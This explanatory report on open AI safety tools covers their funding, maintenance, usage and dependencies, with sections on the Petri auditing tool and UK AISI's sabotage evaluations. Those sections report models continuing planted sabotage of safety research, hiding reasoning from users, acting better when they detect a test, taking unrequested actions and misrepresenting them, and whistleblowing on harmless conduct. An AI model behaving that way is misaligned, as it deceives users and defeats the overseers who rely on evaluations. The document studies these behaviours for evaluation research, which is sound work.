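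AISI also shares the work of maintaining ready-made tests. It developed Inspect Evals, a collection that now has more than 200 tests, with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute, according to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*. On Manifund, where TransformerLens also raised money, the collection's maintainers say that without it, researchers would have to use unmaintained code from many separate projects. The maintainers fix tests when users report problems, the kind of work that Lerner and Tirole expected open-source projects to neglect. Users include AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR.

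### Tools from EleutherAI, OpenAI and Transluce

Before Inspect, EleutherAI had already built a free testing framework, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which runs a large set of standard benchmarks on a model in a consistent way. Hugging Face used it for its public leaderboard of open-weight models. The harness is particularly useful for multiple-choice tests, because it can compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. But companies that sell access to closed models often don't reveal those probabilities.

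OpenAI released its own framework, Evals, with GPT-4 in March 2023. The company offered early access to GPT-4 to people who contributed good tests, which it could use to find where its models failed. Early access was a private benefit of the kind Olson and Zeckhauser described.

Long tests produce more text than a person can read. Docent, a tool from the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, addresses this problem. UK AISI lists it among Inspect's extensions, for summarising, grouping and searching the transcripts of AI agents. A researcher who finds one suspicious action can use such a tool to look for similar ones in thousands of other runs.

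In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open safety classifiers with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, based on its gpt-oss open-weight models. A user writes a policy, such as a forum's rules on harassment, and the classifier decides whether a given message breaks it. Anyone can change the policy without retraining the model. Because the classifiers are themselves trained models, the cost of making them is closer to that of Gemma Scope than to that of Inspect.

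### How Petri stages an audit

A fixed dataset can't react to a model's answers, and setting up a long, realistic situation by hand takes a lot of work. Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, uses one language model to test another. Researchers developed it in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows programme, and Anthropic released it on 6 October 2025.

One of the examples in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tests whether an AI financial adviser would resist a change to its goals. The audit works like this:

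1. A researcher writes a paragraph called a seed instruction. It tells the auditor model to play a partner at a wealth-management firm who wants portfolio recommendations. Files available to the target, the model under test, reveal that the firm will update it the next day to favour high-risk investments, which bring in more fees.
2. The auditor writes the rest of the scene, including the target's background instructions, the partner's messages and descriptions of the tools that the target can use.
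3. When the target opens a file, the auditor makes up the contents. There are no real clients, and the target's actions affect nothing outside the conversation.
4. The auditor adjusts to what the target does. It can also return to an earlier point and take the conversation in a different direction.
5. A judge model reads the transcript, picks out relevant quotations, and then writes a summary and scores the target from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deceiving the user. Anthropic found that the judge invented far fewer details if it collected the quotations first.

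Petri saves researchers time. Anthropic's team once spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning, and recreating it with Petri took about 15 minutes.

Running the audits can still be expensive. The tool's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, describes a default set of more than 170 seeds, each with up to 30 turns. A full run has at most about 5,100 turns per model tested, and usually takes a few hours and considerable paid model use. A researcher can reduce the cost by running only the seeds on one topic.

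### The pilot on 14 models

Anthropic tested Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each acted as auditor, which gave 555 transcripts per target. The same five models then each judged every transcript, producing 2,775 sets of scores per target.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results on most dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic found concerning. Kimi K2's result is harder to interpret because the model often failed to use the simulated tools in the correct format.

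These scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Suppose 10 of the 111 seeds tempt a model to deceive the user, and it scores 10 on those and 1 on the rest. Its average is 1.8. Adding 111 more seeds unrelated to deception would lower the average to 1.4, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Anthropic therefore described the pilot as an illustration and said that Petri was not primarily a benchmark.

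A case study on whistleblowing shows another difficulty. The auditor placed models in fictional organisations and hid evidence of wrongdoing among their documents. Models were more likely to report it to outsiders when told to act independently and when senior managers were involved. But some also tried to report harmless conduct, such as a company releasing clean water into the ocean, even though the documents stated the water was safe. Anthropic took this to support the idea that models sometimes play a part in what they see as a story. A whistleblowing score may therefore partly measure how a model responds to fiction.

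Anthropic also listed several limits of the tool. Petri depends on people to think of good scenarios, and an auditor can't convincingly simulate software that it doesn't understand. Judges are inconsistent. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. Anthropic recommends that researchers read a sample of transcripts themselves before relying on the scores.

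### The trouble with realism

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and so look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, addressed this by rewriting the existing seeds to make them more believable and adding a classifier that sends the auditor's implausible messages back for rewriting. It also added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181.

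On Claude models, the two changes together cut signs of test-awareness by a median of 47.3 per cent, which would lower a rate of 20 per cent of transcripts, for example, to about 10.5 per cent. The researchers worked mainly from cases in which a model said it was being tested. They expected unstated awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

More realistic scenarios also made low scores harder to interpret. Several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had probably missed the opportunity, because it now came later and among more ordinary material. A lower score can therefore mean that a model behaved well or that the test never reached the situation it was supposed to create.

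*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, a September 2026 study, used Petri 2.0's seeds to test ways of making audits more realistic. It first removed 32 of the 181 seeds, some because they triggered content filters or didn't suit the study's simplified version of Petri.

### From Anthropic to Meridian Labs

In spring 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported on 8 May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic said the transfer would help keep Petri independent of any AI laboratory, so that people inside and outside the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. It compared the decision with its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

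The transfer coincided with the release of Petri 3.0, which separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can change one without the other. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software it is used in, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The target receives that product's real instructions and tools instead of ones the auditor wrote. Meridian Labs built Dish with AISI's Red Team, which also works with Meridian on Petri.

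Anthropic's other open testing tool, Bloom, now works with Petri. Bloom examines one behaviour in depth, whereas Petri explores many. Given a description of sycophancy, for example, Bloom generates a varied set of scenarios that might reveal it, runs them and scores the results. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* reimplements the tool on Petri's framework. It advises researchers to publish their full starting configuration with their results, because two groups that both report a "Bloom score" for sycophancy may have used quite different scenarios.

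Anthropic released two major updates to Petri and found a new maintainer, Meridian, whereas OpenAI let its Transformer Debugger decline after the first burst of attention. Anthropic also has a continuing interest in Petri, because it has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. However, Anthropic did not say in its announcement who would pay for Meridian's work, so Petri's long-term funding is uncertain.

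### Tests by outside institutes

AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Petri before Petri's public release. According to Anthropic, the institute later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods, which place a model inside a simulated AI company as a coding assistant.

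UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes an expanded version with 297 scenarios. The institute tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 before their release, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. None of the four sabotaged research on its own initiative.

In a second test, each model received a record of work in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 never. When Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning differed in 65 per cent of cases from what it presented to the user. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5 to 8 per cent.

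The institute warned that a model in real use may never encounter half-finished sabotage, so the second test is less direct evidence of danger. The finding of no spontaneous sabotage is encouraging, but it is less convincing because all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked.

Other researchers have applied Petri to a wider range of models. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) calls it a leading tool for automated evaluation and cites three 2026 studies that used it. In one, Yong and colleagues used Petri as part of an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two examined harmful behaviour by AI agents and misaligned behaviour more broadly.

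### Whether Petri favours Claude

One objection to Petri's results is that Anthropic built the tool and one of its own models tied for first place in the pilot. Anthropic could have unintentionally influenced the result through its choice of scenarios, auditors and judges. Its researchers had also refined the judge's instructions for Claude Opus 4.1.

The judges are the easiest part to check. Anthropic found slight evidence that some of them favoured models from their own company. The clearest case was GPT-5, which gave OpenAI's models lower scores for misalignment than the other judges did. Averaging across judges reduces such effects, but the remaining bias affects developers unequally. The pilot used two judges from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google. If every judge were one point too lenient toward its own company's models, the average misalignment score would fall by 0.4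 for Claude and GPT models and by 0.2 for Gemini, but would not change for Grok or Kimi, whose developers had no model among the judges.

Petri 2.0 used one judge from each of the three companies, which removes Google's disadvantage but leaves other developers with theirs. In its results, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and Grok 4 again deceived users unusually often. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that Grok 4 often took an action nobody had requested and then misrepresented it, so its higher rate of deception is unlikely to come only from the judges.

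The choice of auditor can also affect the results. In the pilot, GPT-5 seemed better than other auditors at finding misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet models, so a researcher who tested Claude only with a Claude auditor might find less misbehaviour. This matters in practice because the September study on realism used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its usual auditor, and the example commands in Meridian's documentation use Claude models as both auditor and judge.

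Claude would still have a less visible advantage even if the auditors and judges were perfect. Anthropic used earlier versions of these auditing agents to assess its Claude 4 models. A company that looks for certain faults before each release and fixes those it finds should do well on a later test for the same faults. The improvement could be real, but the comparison would favour Claude over a model whose developer had focused on different problems.

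Because the code is open, critics can read the scenarios and scoring rules, replace any of the three models (auditor, target or judge) and run the audit again. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) did this with Petri 2.0 and locally run models. It compared ordinary models with versions that had lost the refusals learned in safety training, and repeated each audit ten times. On the "concerning" dimension, Petri's scores separated the two kinds almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.99) with every reliable combination of auditor and judge. Most of the variation in scores came from the target, and little from the auditor or judge.

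This is good evidence that Petri measures something real, and the researchers had little reason to favour it, since they were presenting their own tool, SimpleAudit. But the two kinds of model they compared were very different, and a bias too small to matter there could still change which of two well-behaved frontier models ranks first. The researchers also set out to show only that at least one of Petri's 38 dimensions works.

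AISI's sabotage tests also address the objection. The institute published unflattering results about Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's role in creating Petri did not prevent outsiders from finding faults in Claude. However, AISI tested only Claude models in that round, so its results can't show whether the method favours Claude over competing models.

Under Meridian's stewardship, Anthropic no longer decides alone which scenarios and scoring rules are the defaults, but Meridian's version is still based on Anthropic's work and has a similar number of seeds. It would help more if several developers and outside groups contributed scenarios, and if researchers reported results separately for each auditor and judge.

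Neither measure gives evaluators access to models that a company hasn't released. AISI could test Mythos Preview early only because it was working with Anthropic. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that outside evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and face possible conflicts of interest. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions.

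## How much large developers supply, by five measures

The table below lists 14 of the main tools from the nine cases. The three frontier developers first released seven of them, or half. That share changes a great deal when measured by what the tools cost, who uses them, which other tools they need, or who paid the people who built them.

| Tool | Layer | Releaser | Builders | Funder | Current maintainer |
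|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Library | Neel Nanda | Nanda, Bloom, Meyer, Larson | Small grants | Larson and Meyer |
| nnsight and NDIF | Library and hosted service | Northeastern University | David Bau's team | US National Science Foundation | NDIF team |
| SAELens | Library | Joseph Bloom | Bloom, Chanin, volunteers | Small grants | Chanin and Bloom |
| circuit-tracer | Library | Anthropic | Two Anthropic Fellows, Decode Research | Anthropic | Hanna, Decode Research, NDIF |
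| Gemma Scope (both suites) | Trained artefact | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Google | Fixed files |
| GPT-2 autoencoders | Trained artefact | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Fixed files |
| Weight-sparse models | Trained artefact | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Fixed files |
| Natural language autoencoders | Trained artefact | Anthropic | Anthropic staff and a Fellow | Anthropic | Fixed files |
| Jacobian lens | Trained artefact | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Fixed files |
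| Llama Scope | Trained artefact | Fudan University and Shanghai institutes | The same | Not named | Fixed files |
| Qwen-Scope | Trained artefact | Alibaba | Alibaba | Alibaba | Fixed files |
| Neuronpedia | Hosting platform | Johnny Lin | Decode Research | Philanthropic funds, Anthropic | Decode Research |
| Inspect | Behavioural testing | UK AISI | UK AISI | UK government | UK AISI, Meridian Labs |
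| Petri | Behavioural testing | Anthropic | Anthropic Fellows, MATS participants | Anthropic | Meridian Labs |

"Fixed files" are finished sets of parameters, which need almost no upkeep, but the software that loads them does need it. For most of the autoencoder suites, that software is SAELens. PyPI's *SAE Lens* lists Joseph Bloom and David Chanin as its maintainers.

### Releases in each layer

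Five of the developers' seven releases are trained artefacts:

| Layer | Tools in the table | From frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | 4 | 1 |
| Trained artefacts | 7 | 5 |
| Hosting platforms | 1 | 0 |
| Behavioural testing | 2 | 1 |

The table leaves out the open-weight models that all the interpretability tools need. Large developers supply many of these models too, though unevenly. Google and OpenAI supplied 21 of the 40 on Neuronpedia, and Anthropic supplied none.

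These counts depend on the definition of a release. Counting Gemma Scope's two suites separately and adding Bloom's GPT-2 autoencoders and the SAEBench suite changes the developers' share of trained artefacts from five out of seven to six out of ten. Counting individual autoencoders favours the developers more. The first Gemma Scope has over 2,000, while Bloom, the Fudan group, SAEBench and Alibaba together released about 1,000. But Alibaba's suite has more latents than the main release of the first Gemma Scope.

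A count of releases also doesn't show who maintains the tools afterwards. Seven tools in the table need continuing work: the libraries, the platform and the two testing tools. Anthropic released two of them, but it has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, and outside contributors now do much of the work on circuit-tracer. So no frontier developer is the main maintainer of any of the seven.

### What it would cost to rebuild Gemma Scope

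The computing resources a release required are a better guide to what outsiders could replace if a developer stopped publishing. They are easiest to estimate for the first Gemma Scope, because Lieberum and colleagues reported that it took over 20 per cent as much compute as training GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of storage.

GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so a fifth is 6 × 10²². An H100 processor can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its theoretical best. Lieberum and colleagues got 50.8 per cent of the theoretical speed out of Google's chips in one training run, so half is a reasonable allowance:

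processor-hours = 6 × 10²² / (0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 33,000

Suppose an outsider rents everything at illustrative prices of $3 an hour per processor and $20 a month per terabyte of storage. The computing would cost about $100,000, and storing 20 pebibytes (about 22,500 terabytes) would cost about $450,000 a month. A single month of storage would cost more than the computing unless processors cost more than about $13.50 an hour or storage cost less than about $4.40 a month per terabyte.

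Google's costs must have been very different from those in the example, since its team found storage at least ten times cheaper than generating the activations again. In the example, storing one layer's residual-stream activations from the 9-billion-parameter model takes 115 terabytes and costs $2,300 a month. Generating them again costs only $240, for 80 processor-hours at about two operations per parameter for each of 8 billion tokens. To match Google's result, storage would have to cost about 20 cents a terabyte per month, a hundredth of the assumed price, or generating activations would have to be much less efficient than the example assumes. A company with its own data centres may well pay far less for storage than a university that rents it.

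Someone copying the suite could avoid most of this storage by generating activations during training. Lieberum and colleagues noted that this approach makes more sense for anyone who has little disk space or knows the right settings in advance, and someone copying the suite would already know those settings. The Fudan group trained Llama Scope this way.

Someone reproducing the suite could run Gemma again for each of the 408 main autoencoders instead of storing its outputs, and train all the sparsity levels of each one together. The narrowest autoencoders need 4 billion tokens each and the wider ones 8 billion, so the extra runs take just under 18,000 processor-hours, or about $53,000. The whole suite then costs roughly $150,000, compared with $550,000 with one month's storage. This estimate leaves out failed experiments and the extra autoencoders at a few layers, but it counts some computing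 twice if the reported 20 per cent already included running Gemma.

It also leaves out salaries. Ten people wrote the paper. If each had spent three months on the project at $300,000 a year, their time would have cost $750,000, more than the computing and storage combined. The second suite needed fewer people but about 110 petabytes of data. Storing that much at the same rental price would cost $2.2 million a month.

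Bryce Meyer requested $5,000 a month to maintain TransformerLens full-time. At that rate, $150,000 would pay for 30 months of work. Maintaining a library for several years can therefore cost as much as the computing for a large set of autoencoders, although the library looks cheap because the cost is spread out. Both are small compared with the $9 million that the National Science Foundation announced for NDIF. That taxpayer money is the largest sum announced for any tool in the table, but Google hasn't said what Gemma Scope cost.

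The cost of rebuilding a tool does not measure its value, though. Losing a cheap library could stop hundreds of projects and disrupt research far more than losing an expensive suite for an old model.

### Downloads, stars and papers

TransformerLens, SAELens and nnsight all come from independent groups. TransformerLens had 19,350 downloads a week at the end of April 2026, according to DepScope's automated page about the package, *transformer-lens* (2026). SAELens had 18,241, according to DepScope's *sae-lens* (2026), and nnsight had 6,807 in the spring, also according to DepScope.

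Adding the first two numbers would count many users twice, because SAELens requires TransformerLens, and installing SAELens on a new machine downloads both. If every SAELens download had included TransformerLens, only about 1,100 of TransformerLens's weekly downloads would have come from anyone else. The real number is probably higher, because people who update SAELens often have TransformerLens already.

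pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* (2026) counted about 3.7 million downloads of Inspect in 30 days in mid-2026, or 860,000 a week, which is 44 times the figure for TransformerLens. The ratio of users could be quite different, because the count includes continuous-integration systems, which reinstall a package automatically whenever programmers change their code. The count also varies too much to track the number of users. One version had 1.5 million downloads, or 6.2 per cent of the quarter's total, which implies about 24 million for the quarter. The two earlier months must therefore have averaged about 10 million each. The count then fell by nearly two thirds in a month, which is unlikely to be due to users leaving.

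Download counters also use different rules. Totals run higher on pepy.tech than on PyPI Stats, according to *PyPI in the face*, lesteve's guide to the pitfalls of these statistics. Some organisations keep complete copies of the Python package index, and PyPI Stats explains that these mirrors download every new version of every package. Frequent updates therefore raise a project's download count even if it gains no users. DepScope lists 239 versions of SAELens and 63 of TransformerLens, so the effect should be stronger for SAELens.

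The developers' main contributions barely appear in these counts. Gemma Scope is a set of files on Hugging Face rather than a Python package, and people who try it on Neuronpedia download nothing. The count for circuit-tracer would be misleading for another reason, because the installation instructions on the PyPI page *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* point to one user's copy of the code instead of the version Decode Research maintains.

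Stars on GitHub, the site where most of these projects keep their code, make large developers look more important. A star is a public bookmark that most people never remove. In one snapshot by SourcePulse, TransformerLens had 2,593 stars and OpenAI's Transformer Debugger had about 4,000. Programmers had proposed 36 changes to TransformerLens in the previous month, whereas nobody had updated the debugger for a year. The circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues had 2,210 stars about two months after its release.

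The best comparison on nearly the same date is from April 2026, when nnsight had 891 stars (10 April, according to NDIF) and Neuronpedia had 794 (14 April, according to Ecosyste.ms' *neuronpedia*). Anthropic's Petri had 943 when it was about six months old, while nnsight and Neuronpedia had existed for years. Petri's higher count probably reflects the audience for an Anthropic announcement more than daily use. NDIF's server software had only 44 stars, even though every remote nnsight experiment runs on it, because most users never need to look at its code.

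Packages with similar numbers of stars can have very different numbers of downloads. Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*, a list of packages for sparse autoencoders from around April 2025, showed 313 stars for SAELens and 253 for dictionary-learning. SAELens had about 16,800 downloads in the previous month, while dictionary-learning had 194. Dictionary-learning had been on PyPI for only two months, and many of its users may have copied the code directly from GitHub.

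Papers are closer to what a research tool is for, but they are hard to count fairly. NDIF counts more than 110 papers that used its service or nnsight. TransformerLens has a gallery of eight research projects, all from 2023, but it is a showcase for newcomers and doesn't measure how many papers used the library. Nanda, who wrote the library, is an author of five of the eight, as one would expect if he built it for his own research.

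### Which tools need which others

The dependence between packages is easier to establish, because software lists what it needs before it will run. These are the main connections among the tools in the table:

| Tool | Releaser | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom | TransformerLens |
| circuit-tracer | Anthropic | TransformerLens by default, nnsight as an alternative |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders | OpenAI | TransformerLens |
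| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | SAELens, in the official instructions |
| Petri | Anthropic | Inspect |
| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin | circuit-tracer, SAELens, TransformerLens, EleutherAI's Delphi |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each released something that uses software from an independent group or a government. SourcePulse's *sparse_autoencoder* page lists TransformerLens among the requirements for OpenAI's code. Google DeepMind tells users to load its autoencoders with SAELens. When Anthropic launched Petri, The Decoder reported that the company had built it on Inspect.

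A researcher who follows Google's instructions for loading Gemma Scope 2 therefore installs SAELens. SAELens installs TransformerLens, which needs Hugging Face's Transformers library and PyTorch. If a new version of TransformerLens broke SAELens, Google's instructions would stop working until a maintainer of one of the libraries fixed the problem or the researcher installed an older version.

The libraries depend mostly on general-purpose software. DepScope lists 22 requirements for TransformerLens, counting numpy twice. Four are Hugging Face packages, and three others began at Google, namely protobuf, sentencepiece and lit-nlp, a tool for inspecting models. None of the 22 comes from Anthropic or OpenAI. Protobuf is a format for exchanging data, and most of its users have nothing to do with AI safety.

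Neuronpedia has the longest chain because it combines other projects' work. In April 2026, its attribution graphs came from circuit-tracer and its automatic labels from Delphi. It identified models by their TransformerLens names and autoencoders by their SAELens names. Some of this has probably changed since August, when Decode moved the site to its own engine. The site also depended on one person, which a package list would not show. According to Ecosyste.ms, anyone could generate dashboards for a new autoencoder in half an hour to a few hours, but then had to email Lin to have them added to the public site.

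A bigger limitation is that package lists cover what software needs to run but leave out what researchers need to learn something with it. If Google withdrew Gemma and Gemma Scope, SAELens would still install, but many of its users would have nothing to load. Independent groups supply most of the code that the tools share, while developers and other large companies supply many of the models and trained components that make the code useful.

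### People, fellowships and grants

The division between developers and independent groups is least clear when measured by people, because some researchers have worked in both. Nanda has moved from Anthropic to independent research to Google DeepMind. Three of the ten people who wrote the first Gemma Scope paper (Nanda, Tom Lieberum and Arthur Conmy) also co-wrote work in the TransformerLens gallery. Wes Gurnee also has work in the gallery, and later led the Jacobian lens paper at Anthropic. Callum McDougall wrote the tutorials that TransformerLens recommends to beginners, then did most of the work on Gemma Scope 2. Samuel Marks co-wrote *NNsight and NDIF* at Northeastern and later worked on auditing at Anthropic.

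Most of these people moved from public work to jobs at a developer. The developers gain staff who already know the tools, but the tools may lose maintainers. The list is far from representative because it includes only people named on well-known releases. It leaves out anyone who wrote good free software and never got such a job.

Fellowships also make it harder to say who built what. Anthropic released four of the 14 tools, and participants in its Fellows programme built or invented three of those four (circuit-tracer, natural language autoencoders and Petri). If Fellows count as outsiders, the developers' share of the table falls from seven tools to four. That count understates Anthropic's role, since the company paid for the work and supplied much of the expertise, but counting Fellows as ordinary employees would hide that some of Anthropic's best-known public tools came from a training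 programme.

Funding for these tools comes from three main sources. Developers pay for their own releases, and Anthropic also supports Neuronpedia. Governments pay for Inspect and NDIF. Philanthropic funds and individual donors have kept TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia going, often with grants too small to pay one engineer for a year.

Philanthropy isn't fully independent of the companies either. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, made his fortune at Facebook and has also invested in Anthropic. Both supported AI safety work long before Anthropic existed, so their grants shouldn't be counted as Anthropic's money. But if more of their wealth comes to depend on AI companies, a fall in those companies' value could reduce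 both developers' releases and the grants that might replace them.

### How Olson's prediction holds up

Olson expected the largest member of a group to supply most of a public good. If "large" means having a large research budget, his prediction holds for trained artefacts, since the three developers and Alibaba released six of the seven in the table. But they released only two of the seven other tools, which contradicts his prediction because libraries and platforms are public goods too.

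A fair test of Olson's theory would have to measure how much each group gains from a tool before looking at who built it, for example by counting how many of the group's researchers would use it every week. One can defend the theory by counting Nanda as the large member, since Anthropic already had Garcon and probably valued a public library less than he did, but that judgement is made after the fact.

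The argument better explains where large developers stop supplying tools. Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, and independent groups have filled the gap for Gemma 4 with autoencoders for single layers. In both cases, outsiders would probably benefit from more of these tools, but no single group gains enough to fund them. The argument also accounts for NDIF, which a public body funded because no single laboratory had a reason to provide it for everyone else. It doesn't explain why Anthropic built and published Petri, which outsiders use to test Anthropic's own models.

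Lerner and Tirole's account better explains how the libraries began. Nanda wrote TransformerLens for his own research, AISI needed Inspect for its own tests, and Anthropic uses Petri on every new Claude model. The hiring pattern also fits the idea that public code advertises programmers' skills to employers, though the same people might have been hired for their papers alone.

Their expectation that maintenance would suffer fits OpenAI's debugger well, but Inspect, SAELens and TransformerLens all get regular updates. In each case, someone found money or volunteers for the work. Neither account covers grant-makers in much detail, though without them TransformerLens and Neuronpedia might have stalled in the years when companies were just beginning to use the tools.

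### Do free tools steer research?

Some people worry that a developer can influence outside research without funding it, by giving away the materials that are easiest to work with. A student with three months for a project will probably choose Gemma, which already has autoencoders, over a model for which she would have to train her own. If thousands of students make the same choice, the field may learn much more about Gemma than about models whose developers publish nothing.

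Developers also influence the details of how researchers use their tools. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind offers its widest choice of autoencoders at only four depths in each model (25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through). It advises most users to choose from these, with about 64,000 or 256,000 latents and a medium number active at once. The advice is sensible, but it means that different groups' results may agree partly because they all studied the same depths. Google's sample code for the 4-billion-parameter chat model loads an autoencoder with only 16,000 latents and few active at once, so anyone who copies it unchanged will use settings that Google doesn't recommend.

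Developers can also shape which questions people ask. Lieberum and colleagues listed open problems that Gemma Scope could help solve. Anyone who works on one of these problems is likely to use sparse autoencoders, because the suite consists almost entirely of them. When Google DeepMind gave the method less priority in 2025, outsiders who had built projects around it could not change direction as easily as the company's own team.

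Researchers' choice of models was already limited before these suites existed. Many studied GPT-2 because it was small and TransformerLens handled it well, and NDIF's developers found that papers often used models far weaker than the best available ones. Gemma Scope gave these researchers a newer and more capable model to study, so it may have widened their options even as it directed them to Google's models.

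Independent tools can be just as influential. The TransformerLens documentation links beginners to Nanda's getting-started guide, reading list, videos and *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Through these, Nanda has probably influenced newcomers' choice of topics more than most company releases have.

Outsiders have also used the free suites to criticise the methods behind them. Researchers used Gemma Scope to show that a random autoencoder can score respectably on some benchmarks, and Liu and Han used it to find a misleading label. The Fudan group chose Llama and Alibaba chose Qwen, so researchers who don't want to study Gemma have alternatives. The suites therefore seem to influence which models people study, but there is little sign that this influence protects the developers' methods from criticism.

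The effect of the Gemma Scope suite on which models researchers study could be measured directly by counting the interpretability papers that studied Gemma 2 in the year before and the year after the suite's release. The change could then be compared with that for a similar model that had no suite, adjusting for both models being new in 2024. A rise for Gemma 2 alone would be good evidence that the suite drew researchers to that model, but it would not show whether their papers were worse than those they would otherwise have written.

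### Do private tools make the public shares misleading?

Developers also build tools that they don't publish, such as Garcon and Anthropic's transcoders for Claude. Measuring only public tools may therefore understate how much of the field's technology developers have built.

Counting private tools could greatly change the developers' share. Suppose the developers had built 21 comparable private tools in addition to the seven in the table, and independent groups had kept none private. The developers would then have built 28 of 35 tools, or 80 per cent, but released half of the 14 that outsiders can use. The figure of 21 is hypothetical, because nobody outside the companies can count their private tools. Independent groups also keep some tools private, such as the circuit-tracing code that Goodfire wrote for internal use.

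Which share matters depends on the question. For a student who needs software, the 50 per cent figure is the relevant one, because she can't run a private tool. For a government that wants to know who could inspect a frontier model most thoroughly, the 80 per cent figure would be much more informative. A developer may have good tools for examining its own model while outsiders have good tools only for older and smaller ones, even if the developer has released many tools publicly.

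Private tools can still help outsiders when the people who know them leave or write about them. Nanda, for example, could rebuild in TransformerLens the interface he remembered from Garcon. This works much better for ideas than for trained components such as a Claude transcoder, which nobody can rebuild from memory.

Counting published research instead of tools would not solve the problem, because a developer's share of safety papers could rise without making it any easier for outsiders to repeat its experiments. Anthropic's two circuit-tracing papers would count in its favour, although they came without the transcoders for Claude. SAELens would hardly count, because its users need working software and its maintainers spend their time updating it.
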